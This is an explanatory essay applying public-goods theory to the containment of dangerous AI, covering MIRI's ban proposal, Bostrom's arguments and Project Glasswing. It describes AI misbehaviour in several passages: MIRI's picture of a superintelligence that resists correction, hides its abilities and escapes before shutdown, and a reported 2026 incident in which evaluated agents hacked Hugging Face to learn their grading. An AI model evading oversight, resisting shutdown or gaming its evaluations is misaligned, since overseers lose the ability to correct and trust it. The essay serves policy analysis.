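# Weakest-link global public goods and the containment of dangerous AI

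## How a public good can depend on everyone, on the total, or on one provider

In economics, a public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. National defence is the textbook example. Public goods differ in how separate efforts combine to produce them. For some, the amount everyone gets depends on the total effort, and for others, one provider can supply the whole good. For a weakest-link good, the amount everyone gets depends on whoever contributes least.

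Writers on artificial intelligence have used this idea to ask whether one careless developer could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Some think so, and conclude that every developer must comply with common limits. Others think that one strong and careful actor could protect everybody, or that only the few leading developers need to agree. Much of the disagreement is about how the safety efforts of different developers combine to determine overall safety.

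A few terms recur in that debate. A frontier developer is an organisation whose AI models are among the world's most capable. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The gravest worry is that people could not stop a misaligned superintelligence.

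### Free riding without a world government

A good must meet both parts of the definition to be a public good. Ocean fish stocks do not qualify because each fish that one fleet catches leaves fewer for the others, and satellite networks do not qualify because the operator can shut out people who do not pay. A stable climate meets both parts, and its benefits reach people everywhere, so it is a global public good.

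People who will enjoy a benefit whether or not they pay for it have a reason to free ride, or let others pay. Within a country, the usual remedy is for the government to collect taxes and supply the good itself. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, pointed out in a 2007 essay for Resources that there is no world government to do this, so countries have to supply global public goods by agreement or go without.

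AI safety looks much the same. A company that spends six months testing a model pays for the delay itself, but the testing also protects its competitors' customers. For this reason, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety (*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2025). Mengesha (*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2026) makes a similar argument about preparing for AI failures. Preparation benefits society as a whole, while the costs fall on whoever must slow development, narrow a release or keep emergency capacity standing by. Mengesha therefore expects free riding and holdouts. A holdout is a state or developer that does not join a common restraint, or joins but does not keep to it.

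The public good in AI safety is the absence of a catastrophe, because nobody can be excluded from benefiting from it. Not everything connected with AI safety is a public good, since a company can charge for access to its model and can patent a testing method or keep it secret. When economists' formulas refer to the "amount" of the good, for AI this is most naturally read as the chance that no catastrophe happens.

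### The sum, the minimum and the maximum

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone put in. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, challenged this assumption in 1983. He used the term "social composition function" for the formula that turns separate contributions into the amount everyone gets. A plainer name is "aggregation rule."

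Write g₁, g₂, …, gₙ for the contributions of n parties, and G for the amount of the good that all of them enjoy. Then:

- for a summation good, G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- for a weakest-link good, G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
- for a best-shot good, G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

Hirshleifer illustrated the minimum with a low-lying island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The sea threatens the island, and each inhabitant can build a dike. If four of them build to nine feet and the fifth builds to two, water that rises to three feet comes over the fifth dike and floods the whole island, and the extra seven feet on the other four dikes give no protection. Brooks collects other examples from the literature, including a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship and a chain bridge for which each member of the community looks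 after one link.

Climate change is the standard summation case, since the atmosphere responds to total emissions wherever they come from. Barrett illustrates the best-shot rule with a hypothetical asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful deflection would save everyone, and a second would add nothing. Barrett thinks a single country would find it worthwhile to pay for the whole project.

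Suppose five AI developers' safety efforts score 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2. The units are arbitrary, so the changes matter more than the levels. The world gets the total, 38, if safety is a summation good, the minimum, 2, if it is a weakest-link good, and the maximum, 9, if it is a best-shot good. If the last developer improves from 2 to 5, the total rises modestly to 41, the minimum more than doubles to 5, and the maximum stays at 9. If one of the others improves from 9 to 12 instead, the total also rises to 41, but the minimum stays at 2 and the maximum rises to 12.

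The same three units of effort can produce a large benefit or none, depending on who contributes them and which rule applies. A government funding AI safety would want to know the rule before deciding whether to support the best laboratory or deal with the worst one. The rule also changes what self-interested contributors will do. Nobody can free-ride on a weakest-link good, because a party that stops contributing loses the good along with everyone else.

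### Goods between the extremes

Few real cases are as clear-cut as Anarchia. A low dike might let in only some of the water, and a very good safety team at one company might make up for part of another company's neglect. *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer's (1985) short correction to his earlier article, gives a formula for goods that lie between the sum and the minimum. The formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. This gives the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0. Weights that start at 1 and shrink along the ranking give a result in between.

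With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, for instance, efforts of 2, 9, 9, 9 and 9 produce about 10.4. Three more units from the lowest contributor raise that to 13.4, while three more from one of the others raise it to only 10.6.

Economists call this a weaker-link good: small contributors matter most at the margin, though larger contributions still add something. A different formula, the power mean, covers weaker-link goods and the best-shot end of the range as well. Raise each contribution to some power p, take the average, and then undo the power:

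G = [(g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ + … + gₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, which moves with the sum as long as the number of contributors stays fixed. The formula approaches the minimum contribution as p falls towards minus infinity, and the maximum as p grows without limit. Cornes and Hartley (2007) analyse a more general version in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, building on a suggestion Cornes made in 1993. Their version lets each contributor carry a different weight. They call goods with an exponent above 1 "better-shot" goods, for which the large contributors matter most.

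Here is what the power mean gives for the five developers.

| Exponent p | Efforts 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | Laggard goes from 2 to 5 | One leader goes from 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| −10 | 2.35 | 5.87 | 2.35 |
| −1 | 5.29 | 7.76 | 5.45 |
| 1 (average) | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 8.80 | 8.80 | 10.38 |
| Infinity (maximum) | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The row for −1 is a fair example of a weaker-link good. Three extra units from the laggard add about fifteen times as much as three from the leader, but the leader's still add something, and the overall level is well above the laggard's own 2.

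That reassurance no longer holds if the laggard does nothing. With efforts of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 0, any negative exponent brings G to zero. Cornes and Hartley explicitly define G as zero in this case to keep the function continuous. With an exponent of one half, which still gives more weight to small contributions, G would be 5.76. This matters for AI because a total holdout can ruin some weaker-link goods too, though people sometimes treat the strict weakest-link label as decisive. Whether it does depends on how steeply protection falls as one party's effort approaches zero.

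### Barrett's five categories

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorts global public goods into five categories, and AI Impacts (2016), a blog post from a research project on the future of AI, reproduces his table. "Single best effort" is his name for the best-shot good, such as asteroid defence, and "aggregate effort" is his name for the summation good. He keeps the usual name "weakest link" for goods such as disease eradication, which succeeded with smallpox. "Mutual restraint" describes goods that countries supply by refraining from something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. "Coordination" describes goods that countries supply by all doing the same thing, such as following common standards for measuring time or building oil tankers.

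Barrett is mainly interested in what an international agreement must do to provide each kind of good. With single best efforts, countries must decide who pays, but enforcement is not normally difficult. Mutual restraint, such as abstaining from nuclear tests, needs no financing but is difficult to enforce. Coordination is easy because once enough countries have adopted a standard, the others have little reason to depart from it.

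One field can contain several of these goods. In Barrett's table, suppressing a disease outbreak at its source is a single best effort, whereas eradicating the disease is a weakest-link task. Securing nuclear materials is also a weakest-link task, but non-proliferation is a matter of mutual restraint. "Nuclear safety" therefore does not fit into a single category, and the same caution applies to categorizing "AI safety".

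Unlike the other categories, mutual restraint describes the kind of act a good requires, not how the separate acts combine. Cutting emissions is also a form of restraint, yet Barrett classifies it as aggregate effort. The weakest-link argument for AI therefore needs a further premise, that the least restrained developer determines how safe everyone is.

A little arithmetic makes the premise easier to see. Score restraint from 0 to 10, and let the risk a developer takes be whatever is missing from 10. Restraint of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 then corresponds to risks of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The smallest restraint is 2, which is 10 minus the largest risk. In general,

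min(restraint) = 10 − max(risk).

Calling restraint a weakest-link good means claiming that the danger to the world equals the largest risk anyone takes. The same situation can also be described as a best-shot problem for harm, in which the most reckless party causes a catastrophe that everyone suffers.

Actual risks may not combine so neatly. Suppose that four developers each run an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth runs an 8% chance. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.99⁴ × 0.92, or about 88.4%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 11.6%. That is more than the fifth developer's 8%, so the other developers' risks do matter, but much less. If the fifth developer cut its risk to 1%, the total would fall to 4.9%, whereas if the other four stopped work entirely, it would still be 8%. If the fifth were certain to cause a catastrophe, the others could not reduce the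 total by limiting their own risks.

### Sorting the parts of AI safety

AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to a world in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. It classed the technical problems of giving a system the right aims and keeping it under control as a single best effort. If one country solved them, everyone could use the solution, and some country would probably find the attempt worth making. AI Impacts added that this holds if the countries are not racing one another. It classed refraining from a race as mutual restraint, along with refraining from seizing the benefits of superintelligence for one nation or ruling group.

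The post stated that companies led development at the time, and they still do. The classification applies reasonably well to companies, because a working technique is just as useful whoever finds it. Optimism that somebody will make the effort is less justified for companies, because a country that prevents a catastrophe saves its own population, while a company that does so recovers only a small fraction of the value in revenue.

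In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute review the literature on collective action and AI. They ask separately whether a problem depends mainly on one actor or needs contributions from many, and whether the interests of individuals match those of the group. They do not assign AI safety to any one aggregation rule. Developers who want a common technical platform mostly share the same interests, although many of them have to act. In a race, each developer may gain from haste that endangers everyone. Separating the two questions is useful because the aggregation rule shows whose effort matters but not whether that party will make it.

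Blomquist and colleagues go furthest in dividing the work among the three types. They class developing standards for safety assessment as an aggregate-effort good, and compare it with controlling ozone-destroying chemicals, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. They class basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods, and want them in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone. Their best-shot goods are breakthroughs, such as techniques for making systems robust and methods of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires.

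Classifying standards as aggregate effort is the least convincing of these assignments. The report's case for broad participation rests on "regulatory flight", the movement of developers to places with lighter rules. But if developers can move freely, the rules in the most permissive country matter more than the rules in most others, which is a weakest-link problem. The aggregate-effort label may well fit the work of writing a good standard, but it doesn't fit the work of getting everyone to follow it.

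Technical work has the same split. A safety technique can be a best-shot good while restraint from dangerous development is a weakest-link good, and developing the technique does not ensure the restraint. One laboratory's discovery makes the technique available only if the laboratory shares it, and Blomquist and colleagues doubt that leading AI powers will share advances they regard as strategic advantages. Even if the technique is shared, every other developer has to use it, which may take time and money. Safety research may also make dangerous development easier, a problem the report calls the "safety-capability paradox". For example, research that helps people understand the inside of a model may make oversight easier but also help someone build a more powerful and riskier system. A best-shot success could therefore increase the need for restraint.

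A single calculation can combine the two rules. Suppose the best research effort among the five developers produces a technique of quality 9, which four developers apply fully and the fifth applies at 20%. If the least safe system determines the danger to everyone, the world's protection is 0.2 × 9, or 1.8. Doubling the technique's quality through research would raise protection to 3.6. Persuading the fifth developer to apply half of the existing technique would raise it to 4.5, without new research. The calculation assumes that a technique protects people only from the systems to which developers apply it. If the leader's work could also block or contain the fifth developer's system, a large effort by one developer could make up for a missing effort by another, and the smallest contribution would no longer limit everyone's protection.

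## The case that one unrestrained developer is enough for catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, however careful the other developers were. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. The full thesis, quoted in the online essay *IABIED Book Review*, is limited to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and on anything like present understanding.

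Their argument has three premises: that present methods would produce a misaligned superintelligence, that it could overpower everyone, and that it would not matter who built it or where.

### Why they expect the worst

Engineers build a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. They do not write its goals directly, and nobody can read the numbers well enough to know what those goals are. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's position, divides the difficulty into outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue to the limit, and inner alignment, which is getting a chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well during training for many reasons.

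MIRI's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people did not end up wanting descendants above all else. They acquired other desires, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led to good nutrition until people learned to manufacture junk food. MIRI expects trained systems to acquire similar substitute goals, which match the developers' intentions during training but diverge from them later.

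Developers normally find such faults and fix them. MIRI doubts they could do so here, because a system can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running and keeps that goal. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and developers might not get a second chance after the first serious failure.

Developers have not managed to stop users from tricking existing models into giving forbidden answers, or to stop models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI argue that if developers cannot solve these easier problems, they are not on course to solve the harder one of controlling superintelligence. This evidence supports a substantial risk of catastrophe better than it supports near-certainty. MIRI's research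 leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively, but many experts are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

The second premise is that a misaligned superintelligence could overpower everyone. The argument for it starts with the claim that nothing limits AI to human-level ability. In three days, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to being able to beat any human. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AI systems could help to design their own successors. A system with long-term goals would also treat human interference as an obstacle. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI warns that a superintelligence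 would "not offer a fair fight" and would conceal its abilities until it could win. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that pulling the plug would fail because a smart AI would escape before anyone noticed a problem.

A Lawfare review called the book's thesis unproven and listed whether an AI takeover would succeed among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a proof would have to show that the harm would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that the survivors could not recover. Each step needs its own evidence, and people live in such varied places and conditions that even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors. The Go example provides little of this evidence, since a program that practises against itself under fixed rules does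 not need factories, laboratories or anyone's cooperation. However, the weakest-link argument does not require extinction, because a permanent loss of human control over the future would also affect everyone.

The third premise follows almost directly from the second. If a system can overpower every government, borders cannot contain it, so it doesn't matter which country it started in.

If nobody could contain the system, safety is a weakest-link good, because no one else's efforts could make up for a careless laboratory's neglect. If present methods produce misaligned systems, a more careful developer could not prevent the catastrophe with its own superintelligence, which would be misaligned too. MIRI (2025) accepts this consequence and holds that even if a single project under tight international controls did all the world's frontier development, the most likely result would be that everyone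 dies.

In MIRI's view, then, the outcome depends on whether any developer builds superintelligence, and very little on how carefully they build it. If each developer scores 1 for refraining and 0 for building, and the world gets the lowest score, then one developer who builds brings the world's score to 0 even if four others refrain.

### A draft agreement to stop everyone

In their online *Resources for Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a long global ban on advanced AI development the only real path forward. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement for such a ban. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

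Article I of *An International Agreement* (2025) forbids member states to develop superintelligence or to allow work that materially advances towards it. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so the agreement limits the computation used to train it. It measures this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Computation used | Rule |
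|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The agreement would allow people to keep using existing models, and its technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

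The draft would also require anyone who owns more than sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so people with small unmonitored clusters could not easily break the main limit.

Better algorithms would weaken that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²², and sixteen H100s could train it in 27 days. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without the restriction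 the number of parties who could break the agreement would keep growing.

Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs. At the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. Governments would add satellite images and other intelligence, protect whistleblowers, and open suspected sites to inspectors within 24 hours. Officials would enforce the research restrictions by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work.

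Small hidden clusters are the weak point. The drafters think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. At the speed per chip that they assume for a sixteen-chip cluster, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. The drafters deliberately set this limit below the level at which they expect danger, so reaching it would not be an immediate catastrophe. The margin gives other states time to find a violation, though it shrinks if algorithms improve.

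The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council in which each had a veto. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the book's website, had a fifteen-member council that decided most matters by majority vote. The veto may make the agreement more acceptable to the two leading powers, but it also weakens inspection, because a short-notice inspection needs the council's consensus and either country could block one at its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

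### What happens to states that refuse

Non-member states would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. Members would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence.

If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was developing superintelligence, the other members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could attack the facilities by cyber or military means, but they would have to limit harm to civilians, state their reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has compared the arrangement to a defensive military coalition. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state must give twelve months' notice before leaving,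 and during that time the others may make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The drafters justify these powers by comparison with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. They do not think an AI agreement could survive such exceptions, because a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

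However, the agreement does not need every state's consent. Scher and colleagues believe that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could persuade most other states to join and suppress dangerous development in the rest. Members could switch off or destroy a data centre before it produced a superintelligence but, according to MIRI, could do nothing afterwards. Although every state must refrain, the coalition can force unwilling states to do so if it finds their projects in time. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how well this would work, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

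### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet invented such a technology, but it does not know how to uninvent one.

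Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have policed everyone who owned those materials, and a few people would have wanted to use the bombs. He calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited power to prevent crimes within their borders, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would act destructively even if it harmed them. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

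Small individual probabilities add up when many people could each cause a catastrophe. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%.

Bostrom's black balls come in several types. The easy bomb is dangerous because somebody wants to do harm. Another type carries a hidden danger, so its inventors cause the disaster by accident. Superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it belongs mainly to this second type, but would also belong to the first if it became cheap to build. The hypothesis does not show that superintelligence is a black ball. Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black balls.

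### Why the most optimistic developer acts

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes one mechanism that could lead a well-meaning developer to build superintelligence despite the danger. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference.

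Everyone in the example means well, but their judgements differ. Suppose an action has a true value that each person estimates with some random error, and each person acts if their own estimate is above zero. If any one person can act alone, the action happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, even if the average is well below zero. The most optimistic person, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the value, therefore decides for the group.

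Suppose that an action is harmful, and that its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in people's judgements. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single person will wrongly judge the action beneficial and take it about 16% of the time. With five people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%. With twenty it is about 97%. The chance rises because each additional person could make the mistake, even if everyone is as careful as before.

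Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's view, for instance by discussing the decision, voting, or following the majority. The MIRI draft has a stronger remedy, which requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to consent to a monitored training run. If their errors were independent, both would approve the harmful action in the example about 2.5% of the time. Requiring both to consent would also block more good projects. For an action whose true value is one standard deviation above zero, both would approve about 71% of the time, compared with 84% for a single inspector.

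The curse explains only part of what AI developers do. It implies that the developers who build will be those who think it is safe, yet some of the people leading the work say openly that it is dangerous. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and that Elon Musk has suggested he takes part because superintelligence would arrive even without him. These developers may be motivated by competition as much as by optimism.

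### Multiplying the risks

MIRI's strict version treats building as almost certain disaster. People who consider the risk serious but well short of certain can multiply the developers' chances of avoiding a catastrophe, as in the earlier example with risks of 1% and 8%. If pᵢ is developer i's chance of causing one, and the failures are independent, then

chance of no catastrophe = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

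Each pᵢ can itself be a product of probabilities. If a developer has a 50% chance of building a misaligned system, and such a system has a 60% chance of overpowering everyone, then pᵢ is 30%. Defences that limited the harm would lower the 60% for every developer at once.

If four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and one careless developer has a 30% chance, the total risk is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.70). Halving the risk from each careful developer lowers the total only to about 31%, while halving the risk from the careless one lowers it to about 18%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of carelessness.

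| Careless developer's risk | Total risk | Total if the careful four halve their risks | Total if the careless one halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 32.8% | 31.4% | 18.3% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 47.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |

This is a weaker-link rule. Multiplying the developers' chances of avoiding catastrophe is equivalent to taking their geometric mean (a power mean with an exponent of zero), which lies between the simple average and the minimum. The product equals the minimum when each chance is exactly 0 or 1, as in MIRI's version.

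The careless developer, with its 30% risk, matters mainly because it has so much risk to remove. Cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by about 0.96 points, while the same cut by a careful developer lowers it by about 0.68. A government that could remove a point from either at the same cost would prefer to remove it from the careless developer, but not by a wide margin.

Careful developers can also be dangerous in large numbers. Fifty developers, each with a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, produce a total risk of about 39%. Risk compounds in the same way over time, which matters for an agreement meant to last for decades. If there were a 2% chance each year that a secret project succeeded, the chance of at least one success over thirty years would be about 45%.

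### When developers fail together

Developers' failures are unlikely to be independent because frontier developers use similar methods. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when institutions rely on the same models and infrastructure. Correlation can change both the total risk and the rule that describes it.

Suppose first that each developer's own risk stays the same, but the failures overlap as much as possible, so that whenever a careful developer would fail, the careless one would fail too. The total risk is then the largest individual risk, 30%. The careful four could cut their risks to zero without changing it, so safety is a strict weakest-link good. If instead no two developers could fail together, the risks would add up to 34%, and safety would be a summation good. These totals are close because one developer accounts for most of the risk. With five developers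 at 10% each, the total would be 10% with complete overlap, 41% with independence and 50% with no overlap.

The unilateralist's curse also weakens when people tend to make the same errors. If five people rely on the same evidence and would all make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one wrongly acts is 16%, the same as for one person, rather than the 58% it would be if their errors were independent.

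A shared flaw that developers have overlooked has a different effect, because it adds to the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that present methods produce an uncontrollable superintelligence whoever uses them, and that the earlier figures of 1% and 30% apply only if they do not. The total risk is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.328, or about 46%. If the careless developer stops work entirely, the total falls to about 23%. It cannot fall below 20% while any developer continues, because the careful developers' precautions do nothing about the shared flaw.

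Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put the chance of such a flaw close to 100%. If the chance were 90%, stopping the careless developer would lower the total risk only from about 93% to about 90%, so the four careful developers would have to stop as well.

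## The case that one strong and careful actor can protect everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence could overpower everyone, wherever it started. People who reject that premise, or who expect it to stay false for some years, can treat safety as a best-shot good, meaning that one developer's or country's large effort would make up for another's neglect.

A strong and careful actor could protect everyone in several ways. A leading developer might discover how to make AI safe and give the method to its competitors. It might also build defences, alone or with the rest of society, that contain the damage when someone else's system fails. A powerful state might stop others from building dangerous systems. Sharing a method helps only if careless developers use it, whereas defences and force could work without their cooperation.

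### Giving the method away

Once somebody has found a safety method, others can copy it with little effort, so one discovery could serve every laboratory. The discoverer could also share evidence of risks. Convincing evidence that ordinary training produces systems that deceive their makers would give other developers and their regulators a reason to act before anyone had a solution.

Whether others use a technique depends largely on what it costs them. Customers want products that do what they ask, so techniques that make AI more reliable should spread without much help. Techniques that delay a release are harder to spread. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and wipe out a developer worth $1 trillion. A technique that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth $1 trillion to the world but only $10 billion to the developer's owners. The owners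 gain by adopting it if it costs them $5 billion but lose if it costs $20 billion, even though the benefit to the world is fifty times that cost. A leader might therefore do more good by making the technique cheaper than by making it more effective.

Even leading developers sometimes neglect safety methods they could use. In 2026, hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating them. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented this. They admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want investment in turning research into usable tools, and changes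 inside companies to make sure staff use them. OpenAI is among the richest and most capable developers, so it probably didn't fail for lack of money or expertise.

### A dike around one's own plot

Defences don't require the careless developer to change, but they have to work while it stays careless. The economics of dikes offers some help in judging whether they can. In Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, one low dike lets the sea flood the whole island. Brooks objected that a worried resident could build a dike around all of his own land, including the side that borders his neighbour's.

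Brooks imagines a square island that two residents split down the middle, so that each has a coast as long as two sides of the square. A resident who also builds a wall along the dividing line needs three sides' worth of dike instead of two, but he stays dry even if his neighbour builds nothing. If the neighbour later wants protection, he can use that wall and build only along his own coast. Together they will have built five sides' worth of dike, one more than a joint dike around the island would have needed.

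Two residents are a favourable case, however, because private protection is more expensive for someone with many neighbours and little land. If five residents divide the same island into equal strips running from the north coast to the south, a resident in the middle has only 0.4 sides of coast but needs 2.4 sides of dike to enclose his strip, six times the length of his coast.

A private dike against AI is any protection that works whatever other people do. A bank can fix its own software and call customers before sending large payments. A hospital can keep paper records and equipment that runs without a network. These precautions help against AI-assisted hacking even if a developer releases a model with no safeguards. But an organisation with many connections, like the resident in the middle strip, has a long boundary to guard, and that boundary is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky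 warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

Brooks also points out that a group can sometimes leave its weakest member behind. Second World War convoys, for instance, sometimes sailed on without ships that had engine trouble. The liner Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on its speed to escape submarines. Cutting an unsafe AI system off from payment networks and rented computing power would be comparable, provided people noticed the danger and the system could not get around the block.

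Individuals cannot protect themselves against some dangers. A household cannot easily keep out an engineered virus that spreads through the air, and a company cannot rewrite all the software it shares with the rest of the world. If a superintelligence could defeat every defence that people know how to build, strengthening those defences would not protect anyone. Brooks's objection holds for harms that have to cross a barrier the victim controls, which include a good deal of crime and hacking but perhaps not the catastrophe that worries MIRI most.

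### Project Glasswing

In one real case, cybersecurity defenders got a dangerous capability first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let these organisations repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

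According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks, so attackers would have valued it too.

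Repairs came much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps gave these totals for open-source projects on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
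| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. More than half of the reports had reached them without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that do not exist. A patch also protects only the people who install it.

The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, and said the work of checking had shifted to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six others low in severity. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the count of 217 to a narrower category in Anthropic's records. He added that neither total includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed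 in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

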